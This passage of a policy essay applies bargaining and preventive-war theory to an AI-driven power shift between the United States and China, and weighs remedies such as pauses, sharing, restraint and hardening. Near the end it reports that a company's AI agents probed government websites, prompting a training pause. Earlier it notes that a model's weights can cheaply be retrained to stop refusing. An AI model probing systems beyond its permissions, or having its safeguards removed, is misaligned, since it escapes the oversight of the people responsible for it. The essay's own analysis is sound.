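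Leaders may also face a backlash at home for making concessions. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed the London Naval Agreement, which many in the army and on the right regarded as treason. Even if a leader survives the backlash, a successor may abandon the agreement, so S has to judge the intentions of future governments.

### Small concessions and sudden jumps

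In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied disputes over territory that itself confers power. He found that the two states never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. If R's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each new demand is for c(1 − δ)² of the territory, where c is S's one-time cost of war. With a cost of 2.1 and a 5% discount rate, R gains about half a percentage point a year. R would take about a century to go from half the territory to all of it, and S would never gain by fighting.

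The outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. In calculations from Fearon's model, R takes everything in about fifty years if each extra point of territory adds two points to its chance of winning, and R's demands stop at 70% of the territory if it adds only half a point. Fearon calls the first case offence dominance and the second defence dominance. S can therefore lose everything without a war, and a scheme that promises only peace would not rule this out.

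War becomes possible if R's odds of winning jump at some place in the territory, such as a mountain pass. R must also be unwilling to stop just short of the pass for good, and S must prefer war to even the smallest concession beyond it. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size is enough if the states are patient. Powell notes that this result would be important if it were robust, since rivers and mountain ranges are common. But if war destroys a share d of all later benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), and he finds jumps of that size less plausible.

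### Chips, computing power and access to models

Computing power is a good candidate for bargaining in small steps because governments can count chips and sell or withhold them in batches. R can also let S use an AI model that runs on R's own computers, limit how much S uses it, and withdraw access later. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are less suited to this kind of bargaining because S either has a copy or doesn't, and R cannot take a copy back.

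Weights therefore create the dilemma that Chadefaux describes for a country's first nuclear weapon. If R keeps them, its concession may be too small to satisfy S, but if R hands them over, S may gain so much that R starts to fear decline itself.

The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen gradually, which suggests that AI ability has grown in small steps so far. But even smooth progress in ability can shift power almost all at once.

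Suppose S has ten missile submarines and R has to find all of them to disarm S. If R has an independent 50% chance of finding each one, it will find all ten about once in a thousand attempts. With a 90% chance for each, it succeeds 35% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 90% of the time. Most of R's gain in power comes from the last small improvements in tracking. R could in principle agree to stop at 90%, but S could hardly check whether R had.

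In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets.

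Limiting only military AI systems would help with Chadefaux's problem of wealth and power coming from the same resource, because states could keep the commercial benefits of AI. It would help much less if a civilian system could design weapons or be put to military use within days.

### What each remedy would change

Governments could try to remove S's motive to attack in four ways, each of which changes a different quantity in the models. The table shows how far each quantity would have to change by itself for S to keep the peace, assuming S gets the best terms R could credibly offer. The starting point is a two-year takeoff in which R's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.95, d is 0.2 and the discount rate is 5%. The figures are calculated from the multi-period condition.

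| Remedy | What it changes | Starting value | Value at which S keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow development | Length of the shift, T | 2 years | About 5 years |
| Share technology | R's later chance of winning, p₁ | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Show restraint | S's estimate of the chance that R will press its advantage | 100% | 62% |
| Harden data centres | Share of value that a war now would destroy, d₀ | 20% | 38% |

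The restraint figure assumes that a restrained R would leave S half the benefit. If R sets the terms, the shift would have to be much slower, taking about 12 years, or much smaller, with R's chance of winning stopping at about 0.58.

If R agreed to slow development, S would have to verify that R had no secret data centres and was not speeding up research through better algorithms, which are much harder to see than data centres. R would be tempted to sprint in secret, and inspectors would have to catch the sprint while S could still gain by fighting. That gives them about seven months if the sprint takes two years and twelve days if it takes four weeks.

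A pause can also make the later shift steeper. If R stopped training new systems for five years but kept improving its algorithms and building chips, it might make most of its gains in the year after the pause. S would have the same reason to attack, only later. Slowing development works if it spreads out R's whole rise, so an agreement has to cover how development resumes.

**Sharing technology.** R would be tempted to hold back its newest systems, so S would have to check that R was sharing its best ones. S might use what it received to overtake R, which would reverse their roles. Sharing widely could also help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which is Fearon's main worry about advanced AI.

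**Showing restraint.** R could also keep its advantage and promise not to exploit it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest find that an aggressive government would also want to look restrained, because it benefits even more from getting its advantage without a war. It would accept any sacrifice that did not depend on its later behaviour. S therefore learns little from such a sacrifice, and it does not change R's later war payoff, the term M'(R) in Powell's condition.

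A penalty for breaking the promise lowers that payoff. A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, but a state that dominated all others might not care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish it for deceiving a foreign rival. Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising. R would deposit assets that it loses if it abuses its power. In the example, pressing its advantage would permanently raise R's share of the benefit from 0.5 to 0.76, a gain worth about five and a half years of the entire benefit. The deposit would have to be worth more than that, and someone out of R's reach would have to hold it.

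The United States could instead build AI systems that were unable to threaten other states or would refuse to. S would have to verify that the systems it knew about had these limits and that there were no other systems. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing, so a single inspection would not be enough. R might be tempted to keep an unrestricted copy, or to use a restricted system to invent a weapon or build an unrestricted successor.

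Patell and Guest point out that the measures would only have to last until rivals expected to catch up. R also wouldn't have to convince S completely, since in the table S keeps the peace once its estimate of the chance that R will press its advantage falls to 62%. However, a new government in R might have different aims, and power on this scale might change the current government's aims.

**Hardening.** R can protect its data centres, spread them out and build spare capacity, so that an attack is harder for S or achieves less. S has to believe that an attack would fail, though it doesn't need to trust R's intentions, and R has reason to exaggerate its defences. If S sees R building these defences, it may attack before they are finished. Once protected, R may be tempted to develop AI faster.

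*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without limiting the pace of progress. Countering those weapons would lower p₁ if the United States were the declining state, and it would not need China's consent.

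*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that attacking a rival's AI industry is already impractical, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack. If so, d₀ is probably well above 38% already. But if a one-year takeoff gave R a decisive advantage, S might accept a war that destroyed up to about 85% of the value. Hardening would then be the weakest of the four remedies.

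### Two models of the AI race

Two recent papers use game theory to study whether states would slow down voluntarily. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the first model, a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Later versions add powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable.

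Repeated play makes cooperation harder here, although it often helps rivals cooperate. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole argument on the danger that a race to superintelligence ends in catastrophe. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and neither can attack the other. Racing raises a state's chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. Whether the states race depends mainly on C, how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely.

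Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller power shift therefore makes a pause easier to sustain, just as it makes preventive war less likely.

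If one state is ahead, it may prefer a pause while the other prefers to keep racing. In the bargaining models, the leader would then be the declining state and might consider attacking, but this model doesn't include that option. It can show when a moratorium benefits both sides, but not whether a state would go to war if the moratorium failed.

Roussel and his co-authors think the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is better evidence of public concern than of how American or Chinese leaders weigh the risk against the potential gains. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

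### Where talks and pauses stand

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

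Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models because its agents had probed American government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). A foreign government would find the pause hard to verify, and it does little to slow the United States as a whole if other American companies carry on. Embedded evaluators could eventually provide evidence of such a pause, but only if China had some reason to trust their reports.

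The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to slow its development. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not change the length or size of a power shift.

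On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Because the president opposes slowing AI down, the United States has little to offer in a bargain over T. It could still negotiate over chip sales, access to models or inspections, which would affect p₁ and how much each country can see of the other's progress.
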